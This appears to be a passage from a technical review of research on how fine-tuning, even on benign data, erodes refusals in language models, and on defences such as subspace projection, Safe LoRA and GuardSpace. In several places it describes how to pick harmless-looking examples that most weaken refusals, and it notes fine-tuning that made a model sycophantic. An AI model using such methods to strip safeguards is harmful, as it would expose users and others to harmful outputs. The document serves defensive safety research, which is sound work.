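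He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used a first-order approximation to identify which harmless examples weaken refusals. They compared each example's gradient with two average gradients, one from harmful requests paired with harmful answers and one from the same requests paired with safe replies. An example ranks high if a training step on it should favour the harmful answers over the safe ones. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 66.5% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on the top 100 Alpaca examples, 13.0% after 100 random ones and 3.8% after the bottom 100. Many of the top examples were lists or maths problems. The ranking worked less well on Dolly, a similar dataset, where even the bottom 100 led to 17.5% compliance, about twice the rate for random examples.

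On Alpaca, a calculation at the starting weights predicted much of the damage, which points to ordinary overlap. Springer and colleagues argue that refusals can weaken even without overlap at the start.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

Their argument allows that a fine-tuning gradient may begin almost perpendicular to every direction that refusals depend on. Training can still bend towards those directions later. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights and H the Hessian of that loss. Let F be the Fisher matrix for the behaviour to be kept, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and let P be the projection onto its d most sensitive directions. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

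1. Low-rank sensitivity: λ_d is at least some λ > 0, and the eigenvalues after the first d add up to at most a small ε.
2. Initial orthogonality: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. Curvature coupling: ‖F^(1/2)PHg‖ ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

Hg is the rate at which the gradient g changes as the weights move along g. The third part therefore requires the gradient to turn toward the sensitive directions during training.

The proof treats training as gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously down the gradient and t is roughly the number of steps times the learning rate. Over a short time,

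θ(t) − θ₀ = −tg + ½t²Hg + O(t³)

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions, but the second does. After multiplication by F^(1/2), the drift into those directions has a length of at least about ½γt². Damage is half the square of this length, so Springer and colleagues conclude that it grows at least as fast as

½(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8

If the gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start, the drift grows in proportion to t and the damage in proportion to t².

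A model with two weights, a and b, both starting at zero, shows the effect. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is −a − 0.1ab and the safety loss is 50b². The first gradient is (−1, 0), so training begins by raising a and leaves b alone, and the first-order forecast of the damage to safety is zero. As a grows, the gradient acquires a b component of −0.1a. Since a is about t, b grows at a rate of about 0.1t and reaches about 0.05t². The safety loss is then 50 × (0.05t²)² = 0.125t⁴, which is 0.125 at t = 1 and about 2 at t = 2. (Here F is 100 along b and γ is 1, so the general formula gives the same result.)

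Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues use this to explain why a model can seem stable for several steps and then fail quickly. A developer who tested the two-weight model at t = 0.5 would find a safety loss of only 0.008.

### How far the theorem reaches

Springer and colleagues conclude that projecting updates away from the sensitive directions protects only temporarily, because curvature turns the training path back toward them. But their theorem describes training without projection. In the two-weight model, removing the b component from every step keeps b at zero throughout training, however strong the coupling.

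A projection onto fixed directions fails only if the sensitive directions move. Suppose the refusals depend on b + 0.5a² and the safety loss is 50 times the square of this. The sensitive direction at the start is still b, so the projection holds b at zero, but the safety loss rises to 12.5t⁴ as a grows to t. The fourth power appears again, but here it comes entirely from the model's nonlinearity in the refusals, not from the fine-tuning loss. An appendix to the paper lets the sensitive directions rotate during training. The result then holds only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation, and it still concerns training without the projection.

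The proof of the fourth-power law also has a gap, because its remainder is of order t³, which for small t is larger than the t⁴ term the proof is meant to establish. The gap matters because a model can meet all three parts of the condition and still be damaged much less. If the refusals depend on b − 0.05a², for example, the starting weights are the same and γ is still 1, but the drift in b and the new term almost cancel. At t = 1 the safety loss is below one millionth, compared with 0.125 before. In a real network such a cancellation would be a coincidence, so fourth-power growth remains a reasonable expectation when there is no initial overlap, but the size of that growth depends on the model's nonlinearity as well as on γ.

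Curvature coupling can occur even in a model that is linear in its weights. Take a model with weights a and b whose outputs on two training examples are a + b and −b, and train both outputs towards 1 with a squared-error loss. At the start, the two examples pull b in opposite directions with equal force, so the gradient has no b component. As a rises, the error on the first example shrinks and its pull on b weakens, so b falls by about t²/2 after a short training time t. Because the model is linear, its tangent model drifts in exactly the same way. Extrapolating from the first gradient would miss this drift, but training the tangent model on the same data would predict it.

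The scaling test from the first section can distinguish these cases. In the original example, the weights at t = 2 are about (2, 0.2). Stopping at t = 1 cuts the damage to a sixteenth, but halving the finished update to (1, 0.1) cuts it only to a quarter, because the refusals depend linearly on b. In the example with b + 0.5a² and a projection, halving the finished update cuts the damage to a sixteenth. So damage that grows as the fourth power of a finished update's size is evidence that the tangent model is inaccurate, but fourth-power growth over training time is weak evidence either way.

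Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), all four of whom worked on the original paper, make more modest claims about the same framework in a June 2026 abstract, which a paper index lists under an unrelated title, *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*. The February version called orthogonality "structurally unstable" and alignment fragility an intrinsic property of gradient descent. The June abstract says that curvature "can induce" drift and gives sufficient conditions under which fixed first-order protection can fail. This is closer to what the mathematics supports, although the abstract still says that the three properties guarantee degradation.

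### Harmfulness scores and the overlap score

The experiments in the February paper test two parts of this picture, starting with whether the Fisher matrix has a few dominant directions. Springer and colleagues computed gradients on 100 safe replies, compressed them by random projection and found that the eigenvalues fell off sharply in every type of weight matrix. A matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so only the drop within those 100 is informative.

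The second experiment uses an overlap score. For a weight change ΔW and a random projection R, the score is

OS = (R vec(ΔW))ᵀ F (R vec(ΔW))

where vec turns the matrix into a single list and F is the Fisher matrix of the compressed gradients. Apart from a factor of ½, this is the usual second-order estimate of damage. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had another language model rate the replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The table shows the average ratings. SamSum consists of dialogues to summarise and GSM8K of school maths problems. He and colleagues' gradient method picked the "top" Alpaca examples.

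| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| SamSum | 1.10 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 2.15 |
| Alpaca, 100 random | 1.31 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 2.92 |
| GSM8K, 100 random | 1.10 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 3.42 |
| Alpaca, top 100 | 1.18 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 3.68 |
| Risky financial advice | 4.71 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 3.78 |
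| Bad medical advice | 2.46 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 3.86 |
| Harmful answers | 4.89 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 3.98 |

Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. With LoRA, however, ordinary benign data left Llama-3.2-3B with a harmfulness score between 1.10 and 1.31, compared with 1.11 before training. Training on harmful answers with the same settings raised the score to 4.89, so LoRA was able to change this model. In Qwen3-1.7B, by contrast, 100 maths problems did almost as much damage as bad medical advice. Whether benign data weakens refusals evidently depends heavily on the model and the training method. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also found that ordinary benign data did comparatively modest damage in their setting. They attribute the damage to the behaviour that the data teaches, not to curvature.

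When all weights could change, the overlap score was higher for the harmful answers and the two sets of bad advice than for the benign sets. It did not clearly separate the top 100 Alpaca examples from the benign sets, although those examples raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70. This exception is awkward because the dataset comes closest to the original puzzle of harmless content having a harmful effect. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the random projection or the variety of Alpaca's instructions may be responsible.

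Under LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. The paper gives two possible reasons. LoRA may introduce new dominant directions that the original Fisher matrix does not cover, or curvature coupling may matter more when updates are restricted. Computing the coupling would test the second idea, but according to the paper, this takes too much compute for now.

Even a perfect correlation would not have supported the fourth-power law. The score uses the finished update, so it cannot distinguish between overlap that was present from the first step and overlap that developed later. A direct test would measure the damage at many points during training and plot it against training time on logarithmic scales, where a slope of 2 indicates initial overlap and a slope of 4 indicates coupling. The main experiments include neither this curve nor a measurement of ‖Pg‖, the overlap at the start.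 If that overlap is substantial, it can explain the damage without curvature.

The estimate behind the overlap score, ½ΔᵀFΔ, does much better in another study. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Batra, Karuturi and colleagues report that it predicted the loss of alignment in LLaMA-3-8B across 30 tasks with an R² of 0.991. If this holds up, the Fisher matrix at the starting weights is accurate enough once the actual update is known, and little of the loss remains to be explained by model nonlinearity. They also derive a quadratic law for damage over successive adaptations. Steady movement in one direction would produce such a law, whereas Springer and colleagues' fourth-power law requires the movement to speed up.

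### Splitting forgetting into first- and second-order terms

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, measures curvature during training. The paper fine-tunes Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on mixtures with different shares of narrow data and pre-training data, then trains the model further on pre-training data alone. At each step of this second phase, it splits the change in the fine-tuning loss into its first- and second-order terms, g·δ and ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the weight update.

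The second-order term became more important as the share of narrow data in the first phase rose. The loss had also become sharper along the direction in which the second phase moved the weights. The study concludes that curvature can erase fine-tuned behaviour even when the gradients for the old and new data do not conflict. However, it measured the loss of a narrow skill, not of refusals. The comparison is reasonable because refusals also come from fine-tuning, but the size of the effect in a 70-million-weight model is no guide to its size in larger models.

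The split also measures something different from the drift in the Alignment Instability Condition. Suppose training moves b from 0 to 1 in 100 equal steps and the safety loss is 50b². Of the total rise of 50, the first-order terms of the individual steps contribute 49.5 and the second-order terms only 0.5, because the loss has a slope from the second step onwards. Yet a first-order forecast from the starting weights predicts no rise. A step-by-step count would therefore record drift caused by coupling mostly as first-order damage. A large second-order term means that individual steps are long relative to the curvature along them, which can also happen in a model that is linear in its weights.

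There is also evidence that curvature affects forgetting in larger models, although it concerns general ability rather than refusals. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, measure how far a model can move along an update before a loss begins to rise. The test needs about five or six runs of the model and no second derivatives, so it is practical for models with 7 billion weights. When they applied it to the pre-training loss along fine-tuning updates, they found that mixing in more pre-training data lowered the curvature. GSM8K accuracy was better when the model moved past the point where the pre-training loss begins to rise, while MMLU scores were better when it stayed within that point.

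Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) change the curvature directly in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, and report that sharpness-aware pre-training reduces later forgetting. This is better evidence that curvature affects forgetting than a correlation would be, but a flatter loss can come from smaller output gradients as well as from a more nearly linear model.

### Sharpness in the last layers

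The most detailed study of where refusals fail is *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, September 2026). It argues that an aligned model recognises harmful requests in its earlier layers and that its last layers route this information to a refusal. On this account, benign fine-tuning disrupts the routing but leaves the recognition mostly intact.

They fine-tuned models on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark. The table shows the compliance rates, in percent, for the standard versions of two models.

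| | Complied, before | Complied, 100 examples | Complied, 5,000 examples | MMLU, before | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

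Additional safety training helped surprisingly little. Training Llama on 10,000 refusals reduced compliance to zero, but fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it to 59.6%, compared with 85.7% when the safety training used only 256 examples.

Guo and colleagues describe the damage as asymmetric, with a large loss of safety and a mild loss of general ability. This fits Qwen well after 100 examples. It fits Llama less well, since its MMLU score fell by nearly 14 points and was close to the 25% expected from guessing after 5,000 examples. Some of Llama's lost refusals may therefore be part of a broader breakdown caused by aggressive training.

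To locate the change, Guo and colleagues estimated a Fisher matrix for each weight matrix and used its largest eigenvalue as a measure of sharpness. Safety training had lowered this sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 benign examples flattened the middle layers further but made the second MLP matrix of the last layer 11.2 times sharper. The same comparison for science questions gave a factor of 1.2.

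The loss of refusals may have caused this sharpening, rather than the reverse. Guo and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix from gradients on fixed refusal texts instead of answers sampled from the model. These gradients are small when the model is confident in refusing and grow as refusals become less likely. In a model with a single refuse-or-comply logit, the fixed-text estimate is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability of refusing, while the true Fisher matrix is proportional to p(1 − p). If p falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the first grows sixteenfold and the second less than threefold, even if the Jacobian doesn't change. The low sharpness after safety training has a similar explanation, because that training pushes p toward 1. However, lower confidence in refusing should sharpen every layer, and the middle layers became flatter, which suggests that fine-tuning affected the last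 layers in a specific way.

Guo and colleagues also found that a single direction accounts for 49% of the measured safety sharpness, compared with 27% for science questions. They take this as a sign that refusals depend on a narrow pathway. But refusals resemble one another more than science answers do, which by itself would make their gradients more alike.

Guo and colleagues' causal evidence comes from activation patching, which copies an internal state from one model into another. They replaced the fine-tuned model's state after the last layer, at the position where the reply begins, with the aligned model's state. This restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had over compliance words in the aligned model. But only a rescaling step and the output matrix come after the last layer, so this replacement transfers nearly everything that determines the first word. The result would be close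 to 100% whichever layer had caused the change. Patching earlier layers is more informative. They report that the effect increased with depth and became dominant at the last layer, which supports their account if the jump there was large.

The best evidence for routing is how easily refusals return. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, ten safety examples reduced compliance with harmful requests to zero, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Forcing the reply to begin with "I'm sorry" cut compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000. The forced opening is weaker evidence than the retraining, since an apology tends to lead to a refusal whatever the request. A control with harmless requests would show how much of the effect depends on recognising harm. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) also conclude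 in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour without erasing it.

Slower training could explain LoRA's protection in Llama, but it doesn't seem to explain Qwen's results. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that many ways of stabilising fine-tuning change how fast a model moves along a curve of declining general ability, but not the curve itself. Llama's compliance with harmful requests rose from 2.4% to 44.8% under LoRA, which looks like slow movement of this kind. After LoRA training on 5,000 examples, Qwen scored 71.7% on MMLU and complied with 9.1% of harmful requests. After full fine-tuning on 100 examples, its MMLU score was only two points lower, but it complied with 63.6% of harmful requests.

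### Is gradient conflict necessary?

Results from He and colleagues suggest that refusals weaken because some benign examples have gradients that conflict with safety. If so, fine-tuning on examples with little conflict should be safe. Guo and colleagues also tested this explanation. They ranked the Alpaca examples by two published methods and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 with the least conflict. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model then complied with.

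| Starting model | Least conflict, first method | Least conflict, second method | 100 random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.7 | 66.7 | 76.2 |
| 256 safety examples | 54.2 | 61.8 | 83.0 |
| 10,000 safety examples | 54.6 | 70.6 | 63.4 |

Guo et al. conclude that conflict makes the damage worse but is not necessary for it. This holds only if the examples they selected had little conflict. Their first method ranks examples by how closely each one's gradient matches a reference gradient from harmful answers, with no comparison to refusals. He et al. had tried a similar one-sided ranking on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and it failed. The 100 Alpaca examples ranked safest led to 53.1% compliance, compared with 46.6% for those ranked most dangerous. Compliance for the examples ranked safest fell to 3.8% only when He et al. also compared each example's gradient with the gradients of safe replies.

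The one-sided ranking probably fails because harmful and safe replies to the same request are similar, so their gradients share a large component unrelated to safety. Subtracting one gradient from the other removes that component. Guo and colleagues' figures for the first method, 52.7% to 54.6%, are close to He and colleagues' result for the failed ranking, although the models and judges differ. The second method did worse than random selection for one of the three starting models, so it may not have isolated low-conflict examples either.

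The experiment therefore leaves open whether initial overlap is necessary. The bottom group in He et al. does not show that it is, because those examples should actively strengthen refusals, which could offset damage from curvature. A better test would use examples whose two-sided score is close to zero. If refusals still weakened, and the damage grew as the fourth power of training time, that would be the first direct evidence that curvature coupling breaks safety in a language model.

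## Projecting updates away from a safety subspace

If a few weight directions carry a model's refusals, a developer could estimate them before fine-tuning and keep the update out of them. Companies often publish both a base model, trained only to predict text, and the aligned chat model built on it. The simplest estimate starts from the difference between the two. For one weight matrix this is

V = W_aligned − W_base

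Let the columns of U_k be the k output directions in which V is strongest (its top left singular vectors). The defence replaces the fine-tuning update ΔW with

ΔW′ = (I − U_kU_kᵀ) ΔW

which removes whatever ΔW writes into those directions. This protects refusals only if they depend mainly on the k chosen directions, and it preserves the benefit of fine-tuning only if the new task can do without them.

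### Safe LoRA

The best-known method in this family does the reverse. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, keep the part of the update that lies in the alignment directions and discard the rest. They assume that an update becomes dangerous when it departs from the directions in which alignment training moved the weights. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, they replace ΔW with CΔW, where

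C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, or in a faster version C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

The method projects an update ΔW only when the cosine between ΔW and its projection CΔW falls below a threshold. It needs no data or further training.

In the reported experiments, projection reversed most of the safety loss from fine-tuning. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples, and the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse rose from 3.0% to 45.5%. Projecting about 11% of the adapted matrices cut that share to 8.8%, while the summary score fell only from 50.7 to 49.8 (it was 34 before fine-tuning). After fine-tuning on Alpaca alone, the projection cut the share from 86.7% to 6.7%.

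Some of this protection may come from shrinking the update, whatever its direction. The exact formula for C cannot explain the results, because the matrices adapted in Llama-2-7B are square. For a square V, VᵀV is invertible only if V is, and C is then the identity matrix, which leaves the update unchanged. Yet Hsu and colleagues report that the exact version works nearly as well as the faster one, so their computation probably drops weak directions or suffers from rounding error.

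The faster version, which produced the main results, is not a true projection. It multiplies the part of the update along each direction of V by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is the singular value for that direction. These factors add up to ‖V‖, so if V had a norm of 4, they would average about 0.001 over 4,096 directions, and the step would delete most of a typical update. The results after training on harmful examples alone are consistent with such a deletion. With every adapted matrix projected, the model failed to refuse 3.03% of harmful requests and scored 6.34 for general quality, nearly the same as the original model's 3.03% and 6.31.

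Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, independently tested Safe LoRA on benign tasks with checkable answers. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems raised its accuracy from 45.9% to 68.5%, and 6.9% of the fine-tuned model's replies to unsafe prompts were rated harmful. The most accurate Safe LoRA model kept 67.8% accuracy and cut harmful replies to 3.2%. The safest one cut them to 2.5%, but its accuracy was 49.7%, so it lost most of the gain from fine-tuning. When Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on science questions, Safe LoRA made it less accurate and more harmful.

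These harmfulness figures are harder to interpret when the fine-tuning task has very short answers. After training on multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B often answered safety prompts with a single letter, and the automatic judge rated many of these replies unsafe. Safe LoRA reduced that model's harmfulness from 48.7% to 4.5%, but part of the improvement may have come from the model being able to write sentences again.

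### A null space for harmful prompts

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) restricts which inputs an update responds to, instead of which outputs it can produce. The method, GuardSpace, runs several hundred harmful prompts through the aligned model and collects the inputs X that reach each layer. From these it builds a null-space projector P, as AlphaEdit does from stored keys. Fine-tuning changes the layer's weights by BAP, where A and B are the trainable LoRA matrices. Since PX = 0, training cannot change the layer's output on those prompts.

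As with AlphaEdit, the guarantee does not depend on small updates or a linear network. It holds up to the first word of the reply, because every adapted layer has its own projector. It does not cover prompts outside the sample or later words in the reply, whose activations are not in X. It also requires an exact null space, which may not exist because a few hundred prompts can easily produce more activations than a layer has input dimensions. GuardSpace therefore probably has to treat small eigenvalues as zero, as AlphaEdit does.

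The table shows results after fine-tuning on GSM8K maths problems with some harmful examples mixed in (10% for Llama). "Harmful" is the percentage of replies to unseen malicious prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe. During training, AsFT penalises updates that move away from the alignment direction.

| | Llama-2-7B, harmful | Llama-2-7B, accuracy | Qwen-2-7B, harmful | Qwen-2-7B, accuracy | Gemma-2-9B, harmful | Gemma-2-9B, accuracy |
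|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.4 | 13.8 | 4.8 | 49.0 | 2.0 | 77.2 |
| LoRA | 56.0 | 23.8 | 30.0 | 66.4 | 50.0 | 69.8 |
| Safe LoRA | 36.0 | 23.6 | 10.4 | 50.4 | 6.0 | 77.0 |
| AsFT | 14.4 | 26.0 | 7.2 | 63.4 | 4.8 | 74.2 |
| GuardSpace | 3.6 | 28.0 | 3.2 | 65.4 | 2.8 | 70.2 |

On Qwen and Gemma, Safe LoRA returned accuracy to within 1.4 points of the original model's, as you would expect if it had mostly undone the fine-tuning. GuardSpace kept nearly all of Qwen's gain and was still safer. GuardSpace's result is the best evidence that a projection can separate a new skill from harmful behaviour.

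The projector provides most of GuardSpace's protection. Without it, the share of harmful replies from Llama-2-7B rose from 3.6% to 52.0%. GuardSpace also initialises the LoRA matrices from the parts of W that matter least on harmful prompts, but initialising them from zero instead raised the share only to 5.2%. The protection held when up to 20% of the data was harmful. The projection also helped on clean maths data, where 2.8% of replies were harmful, compared with 8.8% for LoRA.

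With a null space built from 120 prompts, 24.8% of replies were harmful, compared with 4% to 6% when it was built from 220 or more. Springer and colleagues argue that curvature can make a fixed projection fail, but in Zhang and colleagues' test the attack success rate stayed near its minimum through eight passes over the data. Curvature may affect an exact constraint on activations less than a constraint based on gradients at the starting weights.

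### Are the alignment directions specific to safety?

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested both keeping and removing the alignment directions. They fine-tuned aligned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and three Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights) on 20,000 maths problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each update that lay in the strongest directions of V. As a control, they kept the same number of random directions.

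The table shows the results of keeping a quarter of the directions. GSM8K accuracy (in percent) is for the models trained on maths, and harmfulness is for the models trained on harmful answers. Another language model rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| | Accuracy: aligned | Random quarter | Top quarter | Whole update | Harmfulness: aligned | Random quarter | Top quarter | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
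| Llama-3.2-1B | 13 | 17 | 21 | 36 | 2.80 | 3.05 | 3.29 | 4.07 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20 | 23 | 24 | 30 | 1.74 | 1.91 | 2.34 | 3.41 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47 | 50 | 53 | 61 | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.80 | 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61 | 63 | 64 | 72 | 1.47 | 1.50 | 1.71 | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 | 75 | 74 | 81 | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 2.12 |

The top and random directions contained about the same share of each update's squared length. But moving along the top directions always affected harmfulness more than moving along random ones, and usually affected accuracy more too. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions strongly affect behaviour in general, both good and harmful.

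Keeping the part of a harmful update that lies in the alignment directions preserved more harm than keeping the part in an equal number of random directions, which is hard to reconcile with Safe LoRA's rationale. If Safe LoRA still protects refusals, it is more likely to do so by shrinking the update than by pointing it in a safe direction.

The alignment directions may also be more selective than the paper concludes. In Llama-3.2-1B, the top quarter had roughly twice the effect of a random quarter on both harmfulness and accuracy. In Llama-2-7B, the top quarter produced 36% of the full increase in harmfulness, compared with 10% for the random quarter, and 40% of the full gain in accuracy, compared with 30%. The alignment directions therefore seem to matter more for harmfulness than for maths in Llama-2-7B, although the rounded accuracy scores make the comparison imprecise.

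Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers, and removed the top directions. If these directions mainly affected safety, harmfulness should have fallen faster than accuracy. Instead the two fell together. Removing the top directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate.

This finding depends on the paper's plots. The scores in its tables rise with the share of directions, as they would if the directions were kept. Some of the harmfulness scores in the tables also match, to two decimals, those from purely harmful training, so the tables may contain errors.

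Ponkshe and colleagues checked alternative explanations. In the two smaller Qwen models, MMLU scores stayed stable after projection and the models rarely refused harmless requests, so neither general damage to the models nor excessive refusal explains the result. Projecting single layers of the smallest Qwen model did not separate safety from maths either. A Llama-3.2-1B model aligned by direct preference optimisation behaved the same way.

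### A failure of separation

The trade-off can occur even in an exactly linear model. Suppose maths ability rises by a + 0.2b and willingness to answer harmful requests by a − 0.2b, where a and b are changes to two weights. Training on a mixture of data gives the update (1, 0), which raises both by 1. Halving a halves both increases, and setting it to zero eliminates them. A first-order calculation predicts this exactly, so the mistake is assuming that the a direction affects only safety.

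The correct direction to project away from is the gradient of the harmful behaviour, (1, −0.2), which leaves an update of about (0.04, 0.19). This update has no effect on harmful requests but keeps only 8% of the maths gain. An update 13 times as long, (0.5, 2.5), recovers the whole gain. Training under a projection can reach this longer update, but projecting after training cannot. The longer update is, however, more likely to leave the region where a linear approximation is accurate.

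This may explain much of the gap between the two studies. Ponkshe and colleagues projected finished updates, while GuardSpace keeps its projector in place during training, so the model can learn maths another way. The projections also act on different sides of the weight matrix. Maths problems and harmful requests could both need changes to the same output directions, but produce layer inputs different enough for a projector to separate.

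Ponkshe and colleagues looked for other possible safety subspaces by comparing pairs of updates. For each update, they took the fewest directions that held a chosen share of its squared length. With these directions as the columns of Q₁ and Q₂, their overlap measure is

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where k₁ and k₂ count the directions. The result is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one subspace contains the other. Random subspaces of a d-dimensional space would average max(k₁, k₂)/d.

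Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. In the main comparison, the maths and harmful updates overlapped most, and the alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any layer. This is evidence against a dedicated safety subspace, which should have produced a strong overlap between the alignment and harmful updates, since both change safety. In models that the researchers safety-tuned themselves, the maths update overlapped most with the safety update.

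The measure is better at detecting shared structure than at ruling out a small safety-specific part. The maths and harmful updates started from the same weights and used similar training settings, so they could share strong directions regardless of the training data. Two updates could share nearly all of these directions and still differ in one weak direction that determines whether the model refuses.

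The same caution applies to the paper's test of activations. Maths prompts and two sets of harmful prompts produced overlapping activation subspaces, and the two harmful sets were not consistently closest to each other. GuardSpace requires only enough input directions that are active for maths prompts and nearly inactive for harmful ones, and these need not be the strongest directions. Work on activations has also found that intervening along one direction can change the effect of another, even when the two are orthogonal.

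### Refusals that fine-tuning displaces

Bach and colleagues argue that usable safety structure survives fine-tuning. They measured six models' losses on individual texts before and after fine-tuning. The correlation between the two sets of losses was between 0.77 and 0.995 on harmful requests, but never exceeded 0.51 on general instructions. For Llama-3-8B, they also mapped the loss over a small grid of weight changes around the model before and after fine-tuning. The curvature pattern of the loss changed by 1.5% for harmful text and 20.4% for general text. They conclude that safety behaviour has moved to less influential parts of the weight space.

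The correlations only weakly support that conclusion. If fine-tuning lowered the loss on every harmful text by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1, even if the model had become much more likely to comply. The benchmark consists of requests, and a loss computed on the requests themselves would be little evidence of how the model replies. The curvature map shows that two landscapes have similar shapes along two chosen directions, but not where in those landscapes the model refuses.

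The restoration method provides stronger evidence. It increases the loss on harmful data while trying to keep the loss on useful data nearly constant, using the update

Δ = H⁻¹∇L_harmful

where H is an estimate of the Hessian for the useful data. This is the direction of the curvature-weighted unlearning update described earlier, and Bach and colleagues apply it only to LoRA weights. After fine-tuning on Dolly, it reduced harmful replies from Llama-3.1-8B to 3.0%, compared with 11.0% for Safe LoRA and 8.1% for SaLoRA, which keeps new features orthogonal to the original safety features. On Qwen2.5-7B the rate was 1.5%, compared with 3.4% for SaLoRA. On Llama-2-7B it was zero, but Safe LoRA and SaLoRA also achieved that.

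Other studies find that refusals are easy to restore. Guo and colleagues restored them with ten safety examples, and *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a single example can be enough. It attributes this to the low-rank gradients of safety examples, which push the weights in almost the same direction. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a related effect, in which a previously aligned model relearns safety faster than it first learned it.

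Easy restoration shows that changes along a few directions can bring refusals back. Projection also requires that other tasks do not use those directions, which easy restoration does not establish. In the linear example above, raising refusals means lowering a, which also reduces maths ability. Bach and colleagues' method addresses this by taking into account the harm to performance on useful data when it chooses the update.

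Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, tested a single direction. They propose that long early training establishes dominant behaviour and that later alignment moves the model only a short way from it. Further fine-tuning then tends to pull the model back, even on harmless data. They defined a reversion direction from the training history and measured how closely the drift in the model's internal representations followed it. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20.

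Blocking motion along this direction reduced harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss in task performance. Because it comes from an intervention, this result is better evidence than the cosines alone. The cosines exceeded the 99th percentile of an isotropic baseline of random directions in activation space, but that baseline is easy to exceed because real activations vary mostly along a few directions. A stricter control would block another direction along which activations vary as much. The remaining 8.5% also suggests that other directions contribute, unless the model was equally harmful before fine-tuning. Poppi and Lukas do not claim to have found the only safety direction.

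Their result is compatible with the overlap study. Even at their lowest setting, Ponkshe and colleagues removed 1% of the available directions, or about 40 in a matrix with 4,096. Removing one well-chosen direction could prevent much of the damage while leaving almost all directions available for the task.

### Projection compared with penalties on behaviour

A developer with examples of the behaviour to keep can use them without estimating a subspace in advance. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in *Selective Generalization*. Mixed training adds the examples to the fine-tuning data. A KL penalty discourages changes to the model's output distribution on them. Gradient projection applies the gradient surgery used in unlearning, with these examples as the retain set.

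In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give bad medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers to try to keep it aligned on other topics. Mixing in these examples did not improve general alignment. Giving them more weight improved it but reduced performance on the trained task. A KL penalty and direct preference optimisation gave the best trade-offs between alignment and task performance, and Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods.

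In the other experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors, in which users who proposed an answer were always right. The model got better at maths but also became sycophantic, agreeing with users' mistakes on other topics. The examples for preserving honesty showed an assistant correcting false claims about capital cities. Gradient projection gave the best combination of maths ability and resistance to sycophancy. The KL penalty also looked promising, but the uncertainty was large even with six training runs.

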